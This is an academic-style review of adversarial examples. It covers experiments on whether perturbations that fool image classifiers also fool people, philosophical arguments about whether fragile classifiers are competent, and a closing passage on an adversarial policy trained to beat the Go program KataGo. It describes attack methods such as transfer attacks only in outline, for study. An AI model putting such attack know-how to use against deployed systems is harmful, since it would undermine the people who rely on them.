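Adversarial examples count against a network mainly because people still see the right answer. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in 2026 that networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision", or at least that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. The second claim is weaker, because attackers usually find those changes by following a network's gradient, and nobody can do that with a human brain.

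Under some definitions of adversarial examples, people pass the test automatically. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, describes adversarial attacks as those that change a machine's answer but not a person's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject definitions of this kind. They count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered picture. This makes it possible to test whether people ever make such errors, whether changes within the usual size limits can cause them, and whether the changes that fool networks also fool people.

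### Photographs shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues showed ImageNet photographs to 38 people, usually for 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". With so little time, people make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect of the adversarial alterations is easier to measure. The brain also has less time to use its feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack.

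The team couldn't compute a gradient for the human brain, so they had to rely on transfer. They searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to fool a new one. They added a layer to the front of each network to imitate the blur of human vision, which is sharp only near the centre. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the common limit of 8. People could notice changes of this size but could still recognise the object, given time.

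The changes might only have made the pictures harder to see, so as a control the team turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upside-down patterns altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Most participants were less accurate when the pattern was the right way up: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

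In another condition, neither label was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane that the team had altered towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attack's target label more than half the time, which a loss of picture quality alone wouldn't explain. So people in a hurry can be fooled in the same direction as networks.

Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons why the same pictures generally don't fool people who have time to look. The brain's feedback connections may make people more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable to other changes that nobody can find by attacking networks that lack such connections. The experiment can't distinguish between these.

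### A faint influence with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 steps. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Sometimes participants had to pick the more cat-like omelette and sometimes the more truck-like one. This ruled out a simple preference for the sharper picture, which would have led them to pick the same one for both questions.

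The 389 participants in this experiment chose the version the attack had aimed at the class in question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Two other experiments of similar size, with different controls, found effects of 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 points. Even changes of 2 steps had a measurable effect, although people chose the expected version only 52% of the time. A network that was not used to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

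These changes influenced people, but participants made few errors when classifying a single altered picture, even at 16 steps. The small effect still supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that some adversarial changes contain real information about the target class, since there would be no reason to expect an accident of one network's training to make an omelette look more like a cat to a person. Changes designed with networks that compare distant parts of a picture followed the edges of objects more closely than those designed with convolutional networks, and they influenced participants more.

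### Guessing what a network saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict the networks' mistakes. Many of the images were abstract patterns, rather than altered photographs, that networks confidently label as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". In the first experiment, participants chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's 74% of the time.

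Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was above 80% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this doesn't measure how often people and networks agree. In the experiment with 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as better than chance. Half of those with exactly one match also counted, so about 45% of participants would have done so by guessing at random. The table compares the reported shares with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

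| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's first and second choices | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
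| Photographs with an altered corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. They took ten of the patterns and offered people the network's label alongside three wrong labels that would fit about as well. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available. The team also generated new static-like images, on which people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

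Choosing labels to compete with the network's was bound to lower agreement, so the 28.5% isn't a neutral estimate. But it shows how little the participants' success depended on seeing the images as the network classified them. The original experiments also tested whether people could guess a network's error, which is easier than making the same error. With the altered digits, the case closest to ordinary adversarial examples, participants had to name a digit other than the obvious one, and they still picked the network's answer only 16% of the time.

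### Changes that alter what people see

Changes designed with adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They limited the total length of each change. On the same scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 has little effect on people's answers.

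Changes of length 30 designed with an ordinary network also had little effect. When the team used an adversarially trained network instead, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. In a separate experiment with attacks targeting a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

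The likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network ignore many faint patterns, so an attacker has to change features that are more visible to people. But the network doesn't necessarily sort pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study that included online tests with people, makes this point in its title.

The changes were small compared with the distance between photographs but large by the standards of robustness tests. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, moves each of the 150,528 numbers by about 20 steps out of 255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows at most 4 steps per number, or a length of about 6. Gaziv and colleagues also tested the changes on a second robust network, trained separately from the one used to design them. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did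 for the same effect, a much smaller gap than the one between people and ordinary networks.

The participants may not have made mistakes. If a picture of a dog has acquired the features of a frog, "frog" may now be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues could rely on unhurried viewers to confirm that the object hadn't changed, but they warned that this check would be unavailable to anyone trying to fool unhurried people. Some of the pictures made by Gaziv and colleagues may therefore show that a surprisingly small change can turn an image of one animal into an image of another, without showing that people misread them.

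### Why 100% is the wrong ceiling

The same difficulty arises within the standard budget for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90% on pictures altered by up to 8/255, but they didn't attack any people to get this figure. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and got about 1,675 right on average. The team assumed that people would also get right all 7,371 pictures that the network had classified correctly:

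$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%.$$

By the same calculation, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

Of the 727 pictures the team judged invalid, about 39% were deceptive, meaning that most of the human raters gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Removing all 727 raises the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%.

Someone who always reported correctly what an altered picture showed would therefore be marked wrong on some pictures. If the 727 judgements are right, such a person could match at most 9,273 of the 10,000 labels, or 92.7%. This ceiling depends on which network the attack targets. An ordinary network will change its answer after alterations that mean nothing to people, so fooling it less often requires changing the visible object. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid pictures from the test and designing attacks that preserve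 the label.

The 90% also differs from robust accuracy as researchers define it for networks. The team notes that it indicates how well people can see the correct class in pictures designed to fool a network, not how well they would do if the attack targeted them, and nobody has measured the latter.

### Nobody can search a brain

All these experiments tested people on changes designed with networks. Testing a network on changes designed for a different network is a weak test. The thermometer-encoding defence did much better on adversarial examples made for a different network than against an attack designed for it. Nakkiran's designed changes hardly ever fooled a newly trained network, although that network had no special protection against attacks designed for it. People's resistance to changes designed for networks is also weak evidence that they would resist changes designed for people.

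There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have errors close to some pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues point to the argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that sometimes fails in noise must have nearby errors. Suppose a person mislabels 10% of the copies of a large photograph with noise of scale 0.5. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half the copies are within 0.64 of an error, which is less than half a brightness step per number. But the argument treats the person as a fixed rule that gives each picture one label, whereas people may answer differently when they see a hard picture again. The argument also applies only to the noisy copies, so it doesn't imply that people have errors close to clear photographs.

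An experiment on single neurons in monkeys comes closest to a direct attack on a brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found small image changes that strongly affected neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Their results suggest that any picture can be changed slightly to produce such an effect at any site in this area. Single units in adversarially trained networks were more robust than the neurons. The researchers asked how vision could seem so robust when its parts are so sensitive, and suggested that it might not be robust.

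Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that a system can be robust even if its single neurons are not, and vice versa. If the brain combines the activity of many neurons, a change that disrupts one neuron's response may have little effect on the combined response. The monkey results therefore don't show that perception is fragile.

Guo and colleagues propose an experiment on perception as a whole, in which researchers would repeatedly alter a picture according to a viewer's answers. Attacks on networks can already work from outputs alone, but they often need thousands of attempts per picture. A person would get tired and would remember what they had seen in the earlier versions.

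### Performance and competence

Psychologists had faced unequal tests long before this. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). English speakers get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. Babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a support.

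Removing such limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. That failure is better evidence of a lack of linguistic competence than an inability to speak English would have been. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each.

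People may share networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes without showing it in tests, because their eyes can't detect the changes. An ordinary image file can't store the change that made a network label a panda a gibbon, so the change never reaches the screen and nobody could respond to it. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may ignore such changes because of the limits of their eyes, whatever concepts they use to recognise objects. If so, the fact that people still see a panda after the change isn't evidence that they have a better concept of pandas than the network does.

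A network's limits can also hide its ability. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list. It may label a golden blob "bagel" only because no other label fits better. This explanation is more plausible for abstract patterns than for altered photographs, where the right label is on the list and the network gave it for the unaltered picture.

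Limiting people's time or choices can also make them seem more like networks than they are. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog after 63 milliseconds may still know what cats are, so the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues doesn't show that human concepts are as fragile as a network's. People also appeared to agree with networks more when given only two labels than when the labels were harder to tell apart.

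A fair comparison between people and networks sometimes needs different pictures for each. In one experiment that Firestone describes, people recognised objects in small patches of photographs, but their accuracy dropped suddenly once the patches shrank below a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which looked like a basic difference. But the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When other researchers chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too. By analogy, a fair adversarial test would show people images altered to fool people.

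Critics of machines may also be comparing them with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. The idea that no small change could make a person err is an assumption that the experiments haven't established.

Even so, there is a good case that the remaining gap is real, because it has persisted through several attempts to equalise the test. Elsayed and colleagues gave their networks an imitation of the eye's blur and could still fool them. Dujmović and colleagues add that poor eyesight can't explain the gap for attacks that change an object's colour or pose, because people can see those changes well. Veerabadran and colleagues compared people with a network that hadn't been used to design the changes, so the attacker had roughly equal access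 to both, yet the network followed the attack far more often. Even changes designed with robust networks, which affect people most, had to be about twice as large for people as for a comparable network.

The test networks resembled the ones used to design the attacks much more closely than a brain does, which weakens this case. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly even between networks of the same design if the training methods differ, so people may owe some of their advantage to being an unfamiliar target.

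Firestone gives an example of a difference that remains under fair testing, and it doesn't have this weakness. Nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All performed at or near chance. On one version of the task, the best network was still no better than chance after a million training examples, while people needed six. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of labels can explain this difference, and nobody had designed the shapes to fool people or networks.

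## Whether an accurate but fragile classifier is competent

Even if people turned out to be as easy to fool as networks, nobody could infer that networks are competent, since both might be getting right answers for the wrong reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues had this worry in 2014 when they compared accurate networks to a Potemkin village. They didn't spell out their argument, but it needs roughly these steps:

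1. A classifier is competent at recognising cats only if it gets them right for the right reason, by responding to what makes something a cat.
2. A small change that leaves the cat in a picture as it was can reverse the classifier's answer.
3. If such a change can reverse the answer, the classifier wasn't responding to what makes something a cat.
4. So the classifier is not competent at recognising cats, however high its test score.

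Premise 1 relies on the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and succeeding by luck. If one gust blows an archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, the archer hits the target, but not through skill. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems.

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, defend a strong form of the argument. They imagine someone learning the word for "fire truck" in an unknown language from photographs in which every fire truck happens to appear with a short blue line. A learner who thinks the word means "blue line" will get full marks on any test with the same lines, but will miss every fire truck in photographs without them. Thesing and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training forces networks to learn such "false structures", because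 they are simpler than the true ones and fit the data equally well. They cite a theorem that for some tasks a network can be right on every training and test example and still be wrong on inputs arbitrarily close to the training examples. A stable network exists for the same tasks, but nobody knows how to construct it.

Thesing and colleagues define a false structure broadly, as a rule that matches the correct labels on a given set of pictures but differs from them somewhere outside it. A classifier that makes one odd mistake can therefore qualify along with one that has learned only the blue line. They suggest measuring severity by the probability of a picture on which the false rule and the correct one disagree. But that probability is an average-case error rate, which is tiny for many fragile networks.

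### What a reversed answer shows

Experiments support premise 2, that small changes can reverse the answer, for nearly every picture given to an ordinary network. The premise is less well supported for adversarially trained networks, which resist the permitted changes on most pictures. Some changes within the usual size limit also alter the visible object.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work on the philosophy of language and AI, sets out a perspective from which even "misclassification" is the wrong word. On this view, an adversarial example reveals which property the machine had been tracking, and the machine may have tracked it correctly. That may be a good way to describe the machine, but it doesn't make the classifier competent at its task, because the people who set the task wanted cats labelled, and an answer that is correct about some other property can still label a cat wrongly.

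Premise 3 is the weakest, because a pattern that can change a classifier's answer may not have been the reason for the original answer. Suppose two classifiers each add up the evidence from the ears and the fine texture in a picture, and answer "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker can lower the texture evidence by 5.

| | Ears | Texture | Total | Total under attack | Total with texture removed |
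|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Classifiers A and B both label the image "cat" before the attack and mislabel it afterwards. A would have recognised the cat from the ears alone, while B relied entirely on texture. The attack shows that both are sensitive to texture, but only the removal test shows which of them needed it.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives an even simpler example. A model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too, and it computes

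$$z = x + 0.3\,xy,$$

answering "1" if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, and when *x* is 0, *z* is 0. The model uses *y* in its calculation but is right on every possible input. If an attacker could somehow set *y* to −2, *z* would fall to 0.4 for *x* = 1 and the answer would be wrong. That failure wouldn't show that the model had been right by luck before.

It is harder to tell which features a real network uses. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks shows that sturdier features can be enough for most pictures. But neither that result nor an ordinary network's own test score can show whether the ordinary network uses those features, as classifier A does. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) concludes that evidence about a model's predictions doesn't determine whether the model relies on a trustworthy mechanism. To find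 out, someone has to change or remove the features and see what happens to the network's answers.

### Being right often enough

Reliabilists would reject premise 1, that competence requires the right reason, at least as a condition for relying on a classifier. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. If a network labels 95% of the pictures in some setting correctly, someone who believes its labels in that setting will be right 95% of the time, so their beliefs are justified. Adversarial examples count against the network only if they are common enough there to lower that share.

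A version called computational reliabilism adds evidence that the process is reliable. Grote and colleagues list four kinds: formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the trust of relevant experts. They object that the last two assume that a field has settled standards for using such models, while in medicine and criminal justice the arrival of these models has unsettled the standards.

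High reliability can also be easy to achieve. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 98% of the time but detects no cases. Reliabilists can reply that we should measure reliability separately for each kind of answer. But the program's "healthy" answers are still right 98% of the time, so a reliable answer need not involve any ability to recognise the disease.

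It is harder to say where the reliability figure applies. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that trusting a test score in use involves two inferences. The network generalises from its training pictures to similar ones, and then a person assumes that the pictures met in use will resemble those in the test. If that assumption is false, the score doesn't show how well the network will do in use. Spelda and Stritecky add that networks pick up non-robust patterns which very probably exist only in the training and test data. This seems too pessimistic for CIFAR-10, since networks trained to rely on such patterns also do better than chance on a test set that other researchers collected later. But those researchers copied the original collection process, so the result doesn't extend to very different photographs.

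Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can justify the human assumption without circularity when conditions are unstable. They recommend relying on whichever methods have done best so far, using a rule by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that weights *m* competing methods by their past success. After *n* rounds, the rule's success rate is below that of the best method by at most

$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

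With ten methods, that is 27 percentage points after 100 rounds and 2.7 after 10,000. The guarantee holds however conditions change, but it is only relative, so if all ten methods fail, the rule fails too.

Another difficulty is that almost any network is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs, most of which look like static. Stefan Buijsman proposes calculating reliability over a local range instead, a solution Grote and colleagues also discuss. The range covers inputs similar to the actual one and cases where the answer is, or should be, similar. It has to be fairly large, and the success within it must not be an accident. Otherwise someone who "multiplies" by adding would count as reliable for 2 × 2.

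Measuring accuracy over local ranges of inputs gives sensible results where an overall average doesn't. Buijsman cites software that judged gender from photographs of faces with about 99% accuracy for white men and 65.3% for the group it judged least accurately. A user can reasonably believe its answer for a white man but should distrust its answer for someone in the other group.

Adversarial examples fall inside the local range because they are very similar to ordinary pictures. But Buijsman measures local reliability by the share of correct answers over that range, and in the early digit experiments, random noise similar in size to the adversarial changes hardly raised the error rate. A network can therefore be locally reliable around a picture even when an adversarial example is right next to it.

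### The stopped clock and the fake barns

Vandenburgh argues that reliability isn't enough to make a classifier trustworthy, because its users also need to be able to *know* that its answers are correct. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that reads 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Their belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are generally reliable. But they don't know the time, since a minute later they would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

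Many philosophers think the missing condition is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all similar situations where the person would still hold it. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), Duncan Pritchard, who helped develop this condition, distinguishes it from high reliability. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every jump. Pritchard considers such a parachute statistically reliable but not to be trusted, because it could easily fail.

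Fragile classifiers have an error close in pixels to almost every picture, but this doesn't settle the case against them, because distance in pixels is a poor measure of how easily something could have happened. Vandenburgh gives the example of an X-ray. If the patient stands a few centimetres to the left, most of the pixels change, though hardly anything else about the situation does. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the classifier receives the same pixels as in the sick patient's case, but a great deal has to happen first.

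Pritchard's parachute would fail under slight, ordinary variations in the jump, whereas random variation almost never produces an adversarial example. In this respect an ordinary network is more like a parachute that a saboteur with the blueprints could disable.

Vandenburgh therefore concludes that safety doesn't require robustness to attack. Where there are no attackers, attacked pictures are a remote possibility, like a zoo disguising mules as zebras. The possibility of disguised mules doesn't stop ordinary visitors from knowing that they are looking at zebras.

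Attackers change this, for a reason that another case from Goldman illustrates. A driver in a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns happens to look at one of the few real barns. The driver believes it is a barn, with the usual good reasons, but could easily have been looking at a façade. Most philosophers who discuss the case deny that the driver knows it is a barn. By the same reasoning, if enough attackers send altered pictures to a classifier, its users no longer know that an unaltered picture of a cat shows a cat, even when the classifier labels it correctly.

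Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility, such as an attack, as nearby if it is sufficiently probable given the classifier's answer. For example, a detector might label every patient with Covid or SARS "Covid". If there is one SARS patient for every thousand with Covid, only about 0.1% of its "Covid" answers are wrong. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every four with Covid, 20% are wrong, and even a correct diagnosis is unsafe. Vandenburgh accepts that robustness to attack may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and attackers are skilled, as in detecting automated accounts on social media.

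*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) objects that nobody can quantify how improbable adversarial examples are among natural images, because nobody can describe the space of possible natural images. That is true of natural images in general, but the test score does set a limit for images from a single source. If a network classifies 95% of those images correctly, its errors, including any natural adversarial examples, make up at most 5%. On Vandenburgh's probabilistic reading, the ordinary errors may threaten knowledge more than attacks do, since a one-in-twenty chance of error is not remote.

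Safety is also a condition on knowledge, and it can fail without any loss of ability. The driver is no worse at recognising barns in the district of façades than at home. Similarly, moving a network from a private photo album to a public website doesn't change its weights or its answer to any picture, although its users may know less. If competence is an ability, it can't depend on whether attackers are present, so Vandenburgh's reason for setting attacks aside doesn't by itself refute the sceptical argument.

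### How much stability anyone could demand

A sceptic might reply that a competent classifier should at least be robust, attackers or not. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, show that this demand is incomplete as it stands. Robustness always relates a target *T*, the thing that should stay stable, to something else, *M*, that changes. One also has to state a domain *D* of changes and a tolerance *α*. The target is robust if

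$$d\big(T,\ T_{M=m}\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D,$$

where *T*<sub>*M*=*m*</sub> is the target after someone sets *M* to *m*, and *d* measures how far the target has moved.

Robust accuracy requires that the label not change at all when the pixels change within a perturbation budget. The same network can be judged robust under one set of allowed changes but not under another, as happened with Mądry's digit network when attackers could recolor the background.

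Freiesleben and Grote argue that no domain is right for every purpose, since every model does badly under some conditions. Developers of self-driving cars have to worry about attacks, while an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus can ignore them but has to consider that people may change their behaviour in response to the forecast. Within the chosen domain, though, all changes count equally, so a single failure breaks robustness, however improbable it is. The same improbable failure would barely lower local reliability in Buijsman's sense.

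Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that no classifier that distinguishes 2s from other digits can meet one natural demand for trustworthiness. The demand is that whenever the classifier labels a realistic image "2", it gives the same label to every realistic image within some fixed distance *ε*. The proof assumes that any realistic image can be turned into any other by gradual changes that keep it realistic throughout. A handwritten 2 can then be turned into a 3 in steps smaller than *ε*. If the classifier labels the original image "2", it must keep that label after every step, so it also labels a clear 3 as "2". The same argument applies to any two realistic images, so a classifier that meets the demand must answer "2" for every realistic image or for none.

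Adding the answer "not sure" doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies at the border between "2" and "not sure". Hornischer compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If the person could always know when they felt cold, and could know it only if they would still feel cold a moment later, they would still feel cold at noon.

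The theorem doesn't show that today's networks must be as fragile as they are. Robust accuracy is measured only around test pictures, and few of these are halfway between a 2 and a 3, so a score near 100% could still be possible. But no classifier, human or artificial, can have a fixed margin of safety around every realistic picture. Hornischer considers a fixed margin too strong a requirement and a margin that may shrink without limit too weak, and he considers a probabilistic requirement a promising compromise.

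### Whether fragile features are wrong features

Vandenburgh requires a competent classifier to use the right features, but not to be robust to attack. One example is a real Covid detector that did very well in testing, partly because the X-rays of sick and healthy patients came from different collections. The space above a patient's shoulders was one of the features that helped to tell the collections apart. When researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' X-rays, the detector did worse.

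If a classifier recognises a gull on water, the same kind of test replaces the gull with a warbler and leaves the water unchanged. If the classifier still answers "gull", its original answer was unsafe, because a warbler could easily have been there.

To test a non-robust feature in this way, one would add the faint pattern that the network associates with cats to a picture of a dog. The result is an adversarial example, and an ordinary network will fail on it. But for Vandenburgh the failure matters only if a picture of a dog could easily have had that pattern, which depends on what produces it. If cat fur produces it, few pictures of dogs will have it, and the network is using a real sign of cats that people don't see. If it comes from the cameras that cat owners tend to use, a picture of a dog taken with the same camera would have it too, and the pattern is no better than the space above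 the shoulders.

So a classifier that relies on non-robust features doesn't automatically fail Vandenburgh's demand. In their relabelling experiments, Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns predict labels on new photographs, but did not show what causes them. Freiesleben and Grote consider it extremely hard to separate causes from associations. There is some evidence that fragile patterns also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs.

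### Emeralds, evolution and the Doppler effect

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the choice between real patterns and noise leaves out a possibility. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner begins with a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make different predictions for after the date. The puzzle is why everyone expects emeralds to be green then.

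"Green" and "blue" are no simpler in themselves than "grue" and "bleen", even though "grue" has a date in its definition. If "bleen" means blue before the date or green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched in their habits of classification, which might be a historical accident.

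A network's rule for "cat" and a person's rule may likewise agree on every picture in a test and disagree on altered ones. Sceptics treat the human rule as the right one, and Goodman's puzzle raises the question of what justifies this.

W. V. Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. Green things look alike to people because noticing such similarities helped their ancestors survive, so there is some reason to expect that the similarities people naturally notice will remain useful. This answer is practical, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the inborn sense of similarity. It also doesn't show that other similarities are useless. Many birds, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and see differences in plumage that are invisible to most people, and a classifier that used those colours to identify birds wouldn't be making a mistake.

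When people ask for pictures of cats, their use of the word therefore determines which answers are right, but not which patterns in the picture may serve as evidence. Premise 1 is plausible if "the right reason" means something that really indicates a cat, and much less plausible if it means whatever a person would look for.

Buckner also raises the possibility that non-robust features are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. In the Doppler effect, for example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener could wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed. But the drop is systematic, so anyone who understands it can use it to calculate the train's speed, and weather forecasters use the same effect to track approaching storms.

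If fragile patterns are artefacts of how networks process pictures, they could genuinely raise a test score and still mislead anyone who took them to be properties of cats. We would need to know where the patterns come from to decide whether to use them. Buckner suggests looking for the same pattern with several different methods, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact. Li and colleagues reported that non-robust features do poorly under training methods that don't use labels. This is a reason to suspect that the features are artefacts, but it isn't proof, since those methods do little to encourage networks to learn the features even if they are real.

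Even if we knew exactly where these patterns came from, we might not know whether they are legitimate. Engineers call a pattern an artefact partly because they don't want it, and whether they want it depends on the task. The same distortion of a heart signal could help a program that counts beats but cause errors in one that measures voltage.

### What scientists expect of a model

The astrophysicist David Hogg applies a much stricter standard. In a 2022 blog post, *epistemology and adversarial attacks*, he wrote that industry treats a successful attack as a strange feature of a model, but that in many scientific uses one "completely invalidates" the method because it shows that the model isn't doing what scientists expect.

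Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, explain why the standards differ. In machine learning, a model is good if it predicts held-out data well, and its internal workings hardly matter. Natural scientists mostly want to understand what produces the data. For example, Hogg and Villar say astronomers preferred Kepler's elliptical orbits to Ptolemy's system even though Ptolemy's predictions were equally accurate, so held-out accuracy would not have separated the two. Kepler's model fitted with other ideas of the time, such as the Sun's position at the centre.

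Hogg and Villar accept that many uses of machine learning in science don't need that kind of understanding. A particle detector has to decide in a tiny fraction of a second which collisions to record, and a fast classifier can make nearly the same selection as a slow physical model. A network can also propose materials for chemists to test, and how it found them doesn't matter if they pass the tests. A network may be useful for these jobs despite its adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are a much more serious problem if someone presents the network as an account of what makes a galaxy spiral or a cell cancerous.

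### Disagreements about facts and about words

Suppose a network has 95% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. People who agree on both figures can still disagree about whether the network is competent, because they apply different standards of competence.

| Standard | Does the network meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right in the setting of use | Yes, if the pictures there resemble the test pictures | The share of correct answers in use |
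| Answers that could not easily have been wrong | In some settings at most | How often ordinary errors and attacks occur there |
| Reliance on real signs of the object | Unknown | What causes the fragile patterns, and whether the network needs them |
| The same label under every change within 8/255 | No | Nothing further, since the attacks have already succeeded |
| An account of what makes something a cat | Very doubtful | Whether anyone can connect its features to what biologists know about cats |

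Two people can agree about everything the network does, yet one may consider it competent because it is usually right while the other considers it incompetent because its labels are unstable. More experiments won't settle their disagreement, but they can avoid misunderstanding each other by saying what they want to use the network for.

The dispute over real signs is different because its central questions are factual. Researchers could find out whether a fragile pattern comes from fur, cameras or the network's own processing. They could also remove such patterns from ordinary photographs and count how many of the network's correct answers stay correct. If nearly all did, most of the network's successes would resemble those of classifier A, and premise 3 would be false for them. If few did, the sceptics would still have to show that the patterns aren't real signs of cats.

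## From image classifiers to game players and language models

The board game Go leaves less room for dispute than image classification, because its rules settle who has won, while people can disagree about whether a faint pattern in a photograph is a real sign of a cat. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capturing any group of enemy stones that has no empty points left beside it. The best programs play far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker trained to beat one of these programs, which it did almost every time despite playing Go badly.

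### A champion that misjudges rings

The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses the network to explore possible continuations before it moves. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

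On the board, the attacker could only place stones or pass. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run the network on any position. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the attacker learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict the replies. It played early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

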